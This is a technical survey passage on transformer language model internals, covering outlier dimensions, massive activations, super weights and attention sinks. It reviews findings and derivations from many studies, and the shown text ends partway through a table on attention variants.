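Most of these outliers were always positive or always negative, which suggests a large mean. They can also have a large variance. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, half of the most common outlier's values lay between −44 and −35, but these figures seem to include only values beyond the threshold. If the coordinate is about −40 on 75% of tokens and near zero on the rest, its mean is −30 and its standard deviation is about 17.

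### Choosing a threshold

The definitions differ in what they measure and how strict they are. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the BERT-base experiment over five fine-tuning runs, in which MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. They then made such a drop in accuracy part of their definition of an outlier dimension.

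| Source | Quantity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | LayerNorm gain and bias | Both 3 standard deviations from average, in half the layers |
| Puccetti and colleagues | The same, plus damage when removed | At least 5 times the usual loss of accuracy |
| Luo and colleagues | Largest or smallest coordinate of each vector | Same coordinate in most vectors |
| Dettmers and colleagues | Magnitude | 6, in 25% of layers and on 6% of tokens |
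| *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* | Variance | 5 times the average |

Whether a model has outlier dimensions can depend on how they are defined. No coordinate dominates multilingual BERT's cosine similarities, so the model has none by that standard. But Kovaleva and colleagues found three from its parameters, and removing them more than tripled the loss. Thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. They had to loosen theirs to a third of the layers for BERT-large and two standard deviations for RoBERTa.

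He and colleagues avoid thresholds by measuring how unequal the coordinates' sizes are, using a form of kurtosis:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}$$

$K$ ranges from 1, when all coordinates have the same root mean square, to $d$, when one coordinate dominates completely. Centring the activations first made no qualitative difference in their models, which suggests that the outliers there had a large variance and not just a large mean.

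### Why a coordinate needs a cause

One can rotate the residual stream without changing a model's predictions, so something must cause an outlier to stay in one coordinate. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix, and suppose we replace every residual vector $\mathbf{h}$ with $R\mathbf{h}$, every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$, and every matrix $V$ that writes to it with $RV$. Each block then receives $WR^\top R\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{h}$, as before. The rotation doesn't change the vector's root mean square, so it doesn't affect RMSNorm either, provided we first merge the gains into $W$.

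The argument concerns only alignment with a coordinate axis. It leaves open why a transformer has a large shared direction at all.

Elhage and colleagues tested for alignment with the coordinate axes by measuring the kurtosis of a single token's coordinates. A vector pointing in a random direction has coordinates that look Gaussian, so its kurtosis is about 3. (Some papers subtract 3 and report *excess* kurtosis.) The kurtosis of their model's activations was far higher, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3. A kurtosis of 3 therefore rules out an outlier dimension but not a large direction spread across many coordinates.

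### LayerNorm and its scale parameters

LayerNorm's gains are an obvious candidate for the cause of outlier dimensions because each gain scales a single coordinate. *Outlier Suppression* (2022) reports that the gains amplify outliers, and Luo and colleagues found unusually large gains or biases at the outlier coordinates of BERT and RoBERTa. In newer models that normalise only the copy of the residual stream that each block reads, the gains can instead shrink the outliers. In a model trained by Qiu and colleagues, the gain at outlier coordinate 304 fell as low as 0.004, so very little of that coordinate's value reached the blocks.

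Outlier dimensions can form without a separate LayerNorm gain for each dimension. Elhage et al. replaced LayerNorm with a version that had one gain for the whole vector and did not subtract the mean. The outliers remained and, if anything, grew. He et al. removed the trainable parameters from the normalisation layers, and the resulting model had higher kurtosis than models using any of the other normalisation methods they compared.

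Normalisation affects outlier dimensions. The *Outlier Protected* block, built by He and colleagues, removes the normalisation layers before the attention and feed-forward blocks. To keep training stable, it scales down the output of each of these blocks and limits attention scores. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged across layers exceeded 600 in the standard model but stayed below 10 in the protected model, with a similar loss.

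They connect outliers to the similarity between tokens. For vectors of equal length, their identity for kurtosis implies

$$K \le d\;\overline{\cos^2}$$

where $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the average squared cosine over all pairs of tokens. With $d=4{,}096$, a kurtosis of 600 requires a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.38. Strong outliers therefore can't occur among nearly perpendicular vectors. The reverse doesn't hold, because a shared direction can be spread over many coordinates. He and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't prove that similarity between tokens causes outliers.

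### Numerical precision and Adam

Floating-point rounding is another possible cause of outlier dimensions. Adding a small number to a very large one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large values in separate coordinates. But when Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model, its loss barely changed.

They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. When all blocks shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but rotating the vectors back into the blocks' coordinates restored the outliers. When each block had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished. Both models performed about as well as the original. The outliers' alignment with particular dimensions therefore comes from the blocks' weights and depends on the blocks sharing coordinates.

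This left Adam as the most likely cause, because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight. On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about the learning rate $\eta$. A gradient of $(1, 0)$ produces a step of $\eta(-1, 0)$. Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, and the step becomes $\eta(-1, -1)$, which is 41% longer. With plain SGD, the step would rotate with the gradient and keep the same length.

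The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* tested this directly on a 12-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the alignment, at least in a small model, but the post doesn't establish how.

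He and colleagues reached a similar result with SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated coordinate system and updates the rotation during training. They trained 125-million-parameter models and measured $K$, averaged over layers. The first four rows add one change at a time, and the last row returns $\varepsilon$, the constant in Adam's denominator, to its default. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes step sizes depend less on each weight's gradient history.

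| Training | $K$, standard block | $K$, Outlier Protected block |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, default settings | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| Without dropout | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Higher learning rate | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| Larger $\varepsilon$ | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of Adam | 5.1 | 1.2 |

If a single dominant direction were spread randomly over the coordinates, $K$ would be about 3. SOAP and the protected block together give 1.2, so they seem to do more than hide one large direction by rotating it. Changing either the optimiser or the block sharply reduces outliers. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and Adam's per-parameter step sizes.

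*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) proposes that outliers develop because optimisers such as Adam build correlations between coordinates inefficiently, and so increase the size of individual coordinates instead. The argument covers only the expected change in kurtosis at each step and ignores some higher-order terms in the learning rate, so it doesn't establish how outliers develop over a full training run.

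### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues looked for a cause in the text. In BERT-base, the sizes of the two outlier coordinates, 308 and 381, correlated with how often a token appeared in the training data, far more strongly than those of random coordinates did. For coordinate 381, the correlation peaked in the middle layers, where removing the coordinate also did the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation was strongest in the early layers, but removing it damaged word prediction most in the late ones.

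One study tested whether frequent tokens cause outlier dimensions by training three BERT-medium models on differently prepared text. In the model trained on ordinary sentences, each followed by a separator token, removing the worst outlier lowered MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. When many common words were replaced with random rare ones, removing the worst outlier lowered accuracy only from 76.8% to 74.4%. But the altered text also produced a worse model, which the study acknowledges could have weakened the outliers indirectly.

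The third model's accuracy fell from 79.2% to 47.4%, even though it saw about a tenth as many separators. The damage should have been smaller if frequent separators drove the outliers. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one.

Word frequency can't explain every outlier. Puccetti and colleagues also found two outlier dimensions in a vision transformer, which has no word vocabulary. Removing both lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image test from 92.5% to 84.9%. Uneven word frequency isn't sufficient either, since the children's-story model trained with SGD saw the same text as the one trained with Adam. Frequency could still help create a large shared direction, which Adam then aligns with a coordinate.

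### Training without outliers

Outliers form early, so interventions probably work best during pre-training. Kovaleva and colleagues saw them emerge in BERT-medium after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss began to fall. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) also reports that they emerge early. The paper proposes limiting the range of each layer's inputs and penalising high kurtosis in its outputs. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way, with 4-bit weights and activations, remained competitive with a 16-bit baseline.

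*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines three changes to pre-training. It replaces Adam with Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of one weight at a time, uses an RMSNorm with a single gain, and adds a learned projection to the embeddings. The paper reports an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. With 4-bit arithmetic, the model's average score on ten benchmarks was 35.7, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. These figures reflect all three changes, so they don't isolate Muon's contribution.

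Changing the optimiser only for fine-tuning has a less consistent effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam on eight benchmarks and found lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four of them.

### Outliers in recent models

Qiu and colleagues compared four large models on the same inputs. They ranked coordinates by average magnitude over all tokens and layers and found outlier dimensions in every model.

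| Model | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Strong | Coordinates 1806 and 1423 | Coordinate 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Present | Present | Present |
| Qwen3-Next | Weaker | None prominent | Coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | None on real tokens | None | Present |

GPT-OSS has learned sinks and Qwen3-Next has gates on the attention output, both of which give attention another way to reduce its output. These changes remove massive activations but not outlier dimensions, so the two phenomena must have at least partly separate causes. The survey uses average magnitudes, so it doesn't show whether the outlier dimensions have a large mean, a large variance or both.

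A controlled experiment by Qiu and colleagues supports treating outlier dimensions and massive activations as separate phenomena. They trained models with 2 billion parameters and replaced softmax attention with linear attention, which does not force the weights to add up to one. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 510 and massive activations disappeared, but the outlier dimensions persisted. Adding a learned gate after each RMSNorm reduced the largest activation further, to 110. They argue that outlier dimensions help a model rescale its other coordinates through RMSNorm, and that the gate gives it another way to do so.

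## How massive activations arise

Massive activations usually appear in a single step. An early feed-forward block receives a vector with moderate coordinates and adds values in the hundreds or thousands to a few of them. Researchers have traced this step to particular coordinates, hidden units and even individual weights. They describe much the same computation but disagree about what triggers it.

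### Tokens, coordinates and magnitudes

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran language models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. In every model, the extreme values appeared in the same few coordinates regardless of the text, but the tokens that had them differed between models. The magnitudes below come from one layer of each model.

| Model | Coordinates | Tokens | Four largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
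| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | First token | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | First token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468 | 0.3 |

In GPT-2, as in LLaMA2-13B, massive activations appear only on the first token. LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 resemble Mixtral. In LLaMA2-70B, the largest values exceed 15,000.

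Massive activations vary little in value from text to text. LLaMA2-7B's largest activation averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and LLaMA2-13B's averages −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. The ratio between the affected coordinates is also nearly fixed. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is 1.69 times the second, and the third is 1.68 times the fourth, so the two spike tokens have the same pattern at different scales.

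Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, found the same regularity in whole vectors. They collected every LLaMA2-7B vector longer than 500 from all layers over 1,000 passages and found an average angle of 3.1 degrees between pairs. They also report that first tokens have an average length of 932 just after the spike appears. The smaller pair in the table gives nearly the same length, $\sqrt{802^2+477^2}\approx 933$, so the larger pair probably belongs to the delimiter.

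### Injection, transport and cancellation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues recorded what each block adds to the residual stream. They number the blocks in order, so attention blocks have odd numbers and feed-forward blocks have even numbers.

| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks that inject the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
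| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Feed-forward blocks inject the values in all six models, while attention blocks sometimes help cancel them. Between these steps, the residual stream carries the values forward almost unchanged, because the middle blocks' contributions to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. When *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) removed the residual connections, massive activations still emerged in early layers but mostly did not reach later ones.

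The cancelling blocks add values of about the same size with the opposite sign. To describe this cancellation, Wang and colleagues approximate a layer by a matrix $I+R$, where the identity $I$ stands for the residual connection and $R$ for what the layer's two blocks add. If the layer removes almost all of a spike vector $\mathbf{x}$, then $R\mathbf{x}\approx-\mathbf{x}$, so $\mathbf{x}$ must be close to an eigenvector of $R$ with a negative eigenvalue. They found such an eigenvector in layer 31 of LLaMA2-7B, which contains block 62.

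### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

The feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen compute thousands of intermediate numbers, or *hidden units*, and then combine them into an output. Hidden unit $i$ has a gate vector $\mathbf{g}_i$ and an "up" vector $\mathbf{u}_i$, and the weight $D_{ki}$ links it to output coordinate $k$. If $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is the normalised input, output coordinate $k$ is

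$$y_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\;\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})\;(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that it changes the gate values of spike tokens very little overall. They therefore replace $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$, which makes each output coordinate a quadratic form:

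$$y_k \approx \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top S_k\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad S_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i D_{ki}\left(\mathbf{g}_i\mathbf{u}_i^\top+\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{g}_i^\top\right)$$

A symmetric matrix such as $S_k$ has perpendicular eigenvectors, and the quadratic form is a sum of squared projections onto them, each multiplied by its eigenvalue. For the coordinates that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is far larger than the rest. If $\mathbf{s}$ is its unit eigenvector, only one term matters. With the gains merged into the weights, RMSNorm gives $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so

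$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(\mathbf{s}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2 = \lambda\,d\,\cos^2(\mathbf{s},\tilde{\mathbf{h}})$$

(The version printed in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* ends with $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos(\mathbf{s},\tilde{\mathbf{h}})$, which drops the square.)

Squaring the cosine makes the block highly selective for direction. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2$ averages $1/d$, so the formula gives an average output of $\lambda$. A vector that points along $\mathbf{s}$ gives $\lambda d$, which is 4,096 times as much in Llama 2 7B.

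The formula also explains why the affected coordinates rise together. Suppose a single hidden unit $i$ dominates and its gate and up vectors both point along $\mathbf{s}$. The unit's value is then proportional to $(\mathbf{s}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2$, and the weights $D_{ki}$ distribute that value among the output coordinates. Every spike token triggers the same unit, so the ratios between coordinates stay fixed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found this arrangement in Llama 2 7B's weights, where a few hidden units have unusually large output weights and nearly parallel gate and up vectors, and the affected coordinates share almost the same $\mathbf{s}$.

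### Why the first token spikes

Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first in the sequence. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary item of seven models in the first position, and 98.4% to 99.9% of them did. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values.

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so in every head it attends only to itself, with a weight of 1, whatever its query and key. The attention block then reduces to a fixed linear map of the token's normalised vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this map moves first tokens towards $\mathbf{s}$. A fixed map explains why the text that follows has no effect, but not why nearly every token in the vocabulary ends up near one direction, because a linear map can send different inputs in different directions.

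In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for massive activations based on averaging in attention. A later token's attention output is a weighted average of many value vectors, so much of the variation between them cancels out. The first token attends only to itself, so its value vector isn't averaged with any others. When the researchers fed random tokens to LLaMA2-7B, attention outputs just before the massive activations appeared varied far more at the first position than at later ones.

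They then prevented the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it became an attention sink, as spike tokens usually do. This result was close to inevitable because LLaMA2 uses position only when it compares queries with keys, so a token that attends only to itself goes through the same computation as a first token. The experiment confirms that the effect depends on isolation rather than position itself, but it can't show that variance is the reason.

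Li and colleagues tested variance more directly in a second experiment. They replaced the token's attention output $\mathbf{o}$ with $\boldsymbol{\mu}+c(\mathbf{o}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average value vector and $c$ is greater than 1, and the token became a sink. Multiplying the whole output by $c$ did not make the token a sink, even though it enlarges the deviation from $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ just as much, because it also enlarges $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The effect therefore seems to depend on the size of the deviation relative to the shared mean, which fits an amplifier that responds to direction.

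Li and colleagues also trained 152-million-parameter models with an extra RMSNorm on each head's output, which makes the outputs for first and later tokens similar in size. The first token's largest coordinate, averaged over layers, fell from 83 to 34 times its mean magnitude. This suggests that averaging contributes to the spike itself, although the extra normalisation also changes the balance between heads.

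### How delimiters imitate the first token

Full stops and newlines spike in many models even though they can attend to earlier tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to "self-sinking". The embeddings of these delimiters are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm gains, so they have unusually large norms after normalisation. In several early heads, each delimiter then attends mostly to itself. Its attention output resembles that of an isolated first token, and the same linear map moves it towards $\mathbf{s}$.

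An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this explanation because it showed that delimiters can spike without attention. They removed every attention block from LLaMA2-7B and ran each vocabulary item through the model on its own. The full stop, the Chinese full stop, the newline and the start-of-text marker were among the five tokens with the longest vectors after layer 2.

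Attention must still affect which delimiters spike. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or newline in a text spikes. Without attention, all full stops would have identical vectors, because the model does not add position information to the residual stream. Attention must therefore prevent later full stops from spiking, perhaps because they attend to the first one instead of to themselves.

### A single controlling coordinate

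Mao and colleagues object that the near-linear gate describes most models poorly. For first tokens, they compared the vector of gate values before and after SiLU. If SiLU left the vector almost unchanged, the cosine similarity between the two versions and the ratio of their lengths would both be close to 1. They judge that only LLaMA-2-7B approximately meets this condition.

One proposal is that a single coordinate of the normalised input, called the massive activation gating channel, controls the spike. The sign in the table shows whether this coordinate must increase or decrease to cause a spike.

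| Model | Cosine | Length ratio | Gating coordinate | Sign | Dominant hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 894 | + | 1417 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 | − | 0, 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 |

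Their derivation keeps SiLU. Suppose that coordinate $i$ of the input has a large positive value $x$ and the other coordinates stay fixed. The gate value of hidden unit $j$ is then about $x\,g_{ji}$, where $g_{ji}$ is the $i$-th entry of its gate vector. SiLU passes this value if $g_{ji}$ is positive and suppresses it if $g_{ji}$ is negative. The up value is about $x\,u_{ji}$. If $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the list of output weights of unit $j$, the block's output approaches

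$$\mathbf{y} \approx x^2\sum_{j:\,g_{ji}>0} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

For a large negative $x$, the sum runs over the units with negative $g_{ji}$ instead.

Mao and colleagues, for example, fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens and examined the feed-forward block in its second layer. In one sequence, coordinate 894 of the first token's input to the block was 8.807, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. For the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1. The block's output had massive activations of around 400 for the first token and none for the others.

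Hidden unit 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum's squared coefficients, so the output is nearly that unit's output weights multiplied by $x^2$. An input of $x = 8.8$ gives 400 in the largest coordinate, and $8.8^2 \approx 77$, so that coordinate is roughly $5.2\,x^2$. Halving the input to 4.4 should reduce it to about 100. An input near 1 would give about 5, although the approximation is unreliable when $x$ is no larger than the other coordinates.

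Mao and colleagues also gave the block random inputs. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742.

The two accounts are closer than they appear from the objection. If $\mathbf{s}$ points along coordinate 894, then $\lambda(\mathbf{s}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2$ is $\lambda x^2$. The near-linearity test also covers thousands of hidden units, most of which contribute little to the spike. SiLU turns 5 into 4.97 and −5 into −0.03, so it can be almost linear for a dominant unit with a large positive gate value even when it is not across all the units.

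Where they do differ, the evidence favours Mao and colleagues. A pure quadratic form gives the same output for $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ and $-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, but the gate makes the output depend on the sign. Massive activations appeared when they set coordinate 894 of the first token to +25, but not when they set it to −25.

The same experiment casts doubt on whether this coordinate alone controls the spike. Without intervention, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. This share stayed the same when the coordinate was set to any value down to about −2.5, and fell to 46% only below −7.5. Setting the coordinate to zero removes the $x^2$ term, yet the first token still received the same share. Either a much smaller spike is enough to attract this attention, or other coordinates also help to trigger the spike. The second possibility would fit a trigger direction spread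 over several coordinates.

### A single layer and a single weight

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to one "Massive Emergence Layer", which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before that layer, the RMSNorm outputs for the first token and the other tokens have similar lengths. At layer 7, the first token's output becomes much longer and more concentrated in the coordinates with the largest RMSNorm gains. The feed-forward block then amplifies it. They conclude that the feed-forward block is the main cause of the massive activations and that the gains regulate their size.

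This adds a detail to the other accounts without contradicting them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues merge the gains into the weights, so $\lambda$ and $\mathbf{s}$ already include the gains' effect. Mao and colleagues measure their gating coordinate after the gains are applied, so an unusually large gain could be one reason it stands out. But a single layer isn't always enough, as Qwen2.5-7B has two injecting blocks in different layers.

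*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the spike further, to individual weights. In Llama-7B, hidden unit 7003 takes an extreme value in an early feed-forward block, and the weight that links it to coordinate 3968 is also large. Their product dominates the sum for that coordinate, so $y_k\approx D_{ki}z_i$, where $y_k$ is the coordinate's output, $D_{ki}$ is the weight and $z_i$ is the hidden unit's value. A single prompt is therefore enough to locate the weight, because the extreme hidden unit gives its column and the extreme output coordinate gives its row. Most of the models examined have at most three such *super weights*, and Phi-3-mini has six.

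Setting the super weight to zero shrank the massive activation by 75% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Zeroing 7,000 of the largest other weights raised perplexity only to 6.08. Restoring the massive activation by hand, with the super weight still removed, recovered about 42% of the lost benchmark accuracy. The super weight must therefore also matter in other ways, plausibly through its effect on other tokens.

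In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by zeroing the weights at their published locations. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they chose weights by size alone, and zeroing them had no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but this is premature because they selected weights differently in the two groups. A large weight contributes little if the activation of its hidden unit stays small. Mao and colleagues found dominant hidden units in two of the unaffected models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zeroing the largest output weights of those units would be a better test.

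The accounts agree most closely on LLaMA2-7B. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in coordinate 2533. Yu, Wang and colleagues identified the weight from hidden unit 7890 to coordinate 2533 as the model's super weight. Mao and colleagues list unit 7890 as one of two that dominate the output. Li and colleagues found that the unit has exceptionally long gate and up vectors, responds strongly to the first token and sends most of its output to a few coordinates, including 2533. All four groups place their findings in the same feed-forward block.

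### What the mechanism leaves open

Other mechanisms can also produce a spike. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models using different blocks instead of the usual feed-forward design and measured the largest activation in each model.

| Block | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (the standard gated design) | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| GeLU (two layers, no separate gate) | 3,369 | 10.1 |
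| Single linear layer | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention only | 637 | 10.8 |

A GeLU block's output grows roughly linearly for large inputs because the block does not multiply two projections of its input. Its spikes were still nearly as large as those of blocks that do. Quadratic growth is therefore an effective way to produce massive activations, but it is not necessary. In the linear and attention-only models, the spikes grew gradually over several layers.

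The exact size of a spike also seems to matter little. Training without weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity, while training on twice as much text lowered it to 1,848 and improved perplexity. Once a few coordinates dominate a vector, making them larger barely changes RMSNorm's output, so minimizing the loss does little to push them toward a particular size.

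None of these accounts explains why training selects a particular coordinate or hidden unit. The selection seems to happen early in training. In the Pythia models, Wang and colleagues found unusually long vectors for first tokens and full stops after 5,000 of 143,000 training steps. They suspect that restricting attention to earlier tokens is one cause, because they found no such vectors in BERT, DistilBERT or RoBERTa, where every token can attend to the whole text. But those models also normalise the residual stream after every block, which alone would keep very large values from persisting.

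## Attention sinks and compression

In most language models, the tokens with massive activations (spike tokens) are also attention sinks, meaning that they receive most of the attention. The normalisation before each attention block links the two by turning different spike tokens into nearly the same vector. However, models can also learn attention sinks without massive activations. A single spike token also makes a whole text's activations look compressed into one direction, though the compression may involve only that token.

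### Discovery and measurement

Xiao and colleagues came across attention sinks while trying to run language models on text of unlimited length. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the simplest way to limit memory is to keep only the most recent ones. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. The content of those first four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with newlines raised the perplexity only to 5.60.

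The collapse occurs because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one. If the first token has 90% of the attention, deleting it multiplies every other weight by ten, so a head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a lot. The effect is smaller in some models, such as Falcon-7B, whose perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9 without the initial tokens.

The usual measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For the first token in a text of $T$ tokens, a head's *sink score* is the average attention that the token receives:

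$$\text{sink score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} a_{i1}$$

The *sink rate* is the share of heads whose score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3, which is about 19 times the average attention per token in a text of 64 tokens. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B and 77% of those in GPT2-XL have a sink on the first token. With random tokens instead of natural text, the rates fall only to 91% and 70%.

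When the text is a single token repeated throughout, the sink rate falls to 0% in LLaMA3-8B but only to 62% in GPT2-XL. LLaMA3 adds no position information to the residual stream, so identical tokens have identical vectors at every layer. They all become spike tokens and share the attention equally. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, so its first token still differs from the others.

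Many models start every text with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which becomes the sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on this token in a typical prompt. But *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) points out that models without a BOS token also have sinks in the first position, so the special token's embedding can't be the only cause.

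### From spike token to fixed key

The two spike tokens of LLaMA2-7B have the same pattern of large values at different scales. RMSNorm rescales every vector to the same length, $\sqrt{4096}=64$. The table gives magnitudes with all gains set to 1.

| Token | Large coordinate 1 | Large coordinate 2 | Typical other coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spike token, before | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| First spike token, after | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0.014 |
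| Second spike token, before | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| Second spike token, after | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.004 |

The two normalised vectors are almost identical, although one original was more than three times as long as the other. Whatever distinguished the tokens was in the other 4,094 coordinates, which are now close to zero. In an ordinary token, those coordinates would be around 1.

A head computes its key by multiplying the normalised vector $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ by a matrix $W_K$. Only two coordinates of a spike token matter, so its key is approximately

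$$\mathbf{k} \approx \tilde{h}_a\mathbf{w}_a + \tilde{h}_b\mathbf{w}_b$$

where $\mathbf{w}_a$ and $\mathbf{w}_b$ are the columns of $W_K$ for those coordinates. Every spike token in every text therefore has nearly the same key before the model applies its position encoding. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space. A head becomes a sink head if training aligns its queries with this fixed key more closely than with the keys of ordinary tokens. In other heads, the queries match ordinary keys about as well, and no sink forms.

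For a sink token to take 90% of the attention from 999 other tokens with equal scores, its score must be higher than theirs by $\ln(9\times 999)\approx 9.1$. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in LLaMA3-8B point in almost the same direction as the queries but are shorter than other tokens' keys, so key length doesn't explain this gap. Larger heads probably make such a gap easier to learn. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, 4% of heads had sinks when heads had 8 dimensions, and 46% did when heads had 128.

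Interventions on trained models support this account. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) zeroed the three columns of $W_K$ that read GPT-2's massive activations. This weakened the sink, while zeroing three random columns had almost no effect. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) removed the sink from Llama-3-8B by clamping three coordinates that carry massive activations.

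However, Li reports that models with LayerNorm, including GPT-2, produce their sinks elsewhere. The results of the two interventions may disagree because clamping a huge coordinate makes all the others larger after normalisation, which could give the key matrix another way to distinguish the first token. Zeroing the weights leaves the other coordinates as small as before.

### Doing nothing

The most common explanation of why models learn sinks is that softmax leaves a head no other easy way to have almost no effect. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, attending to the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

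Barbero and colleagues describe an example in the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. For this head, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS has the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by changing attention in models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters. In some models, they gave each head an extra learned key that belongs to no token, paired with a fixed value vector. In others, they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately.

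| Attention | Sink rate, first token | Sink rate, extra key | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
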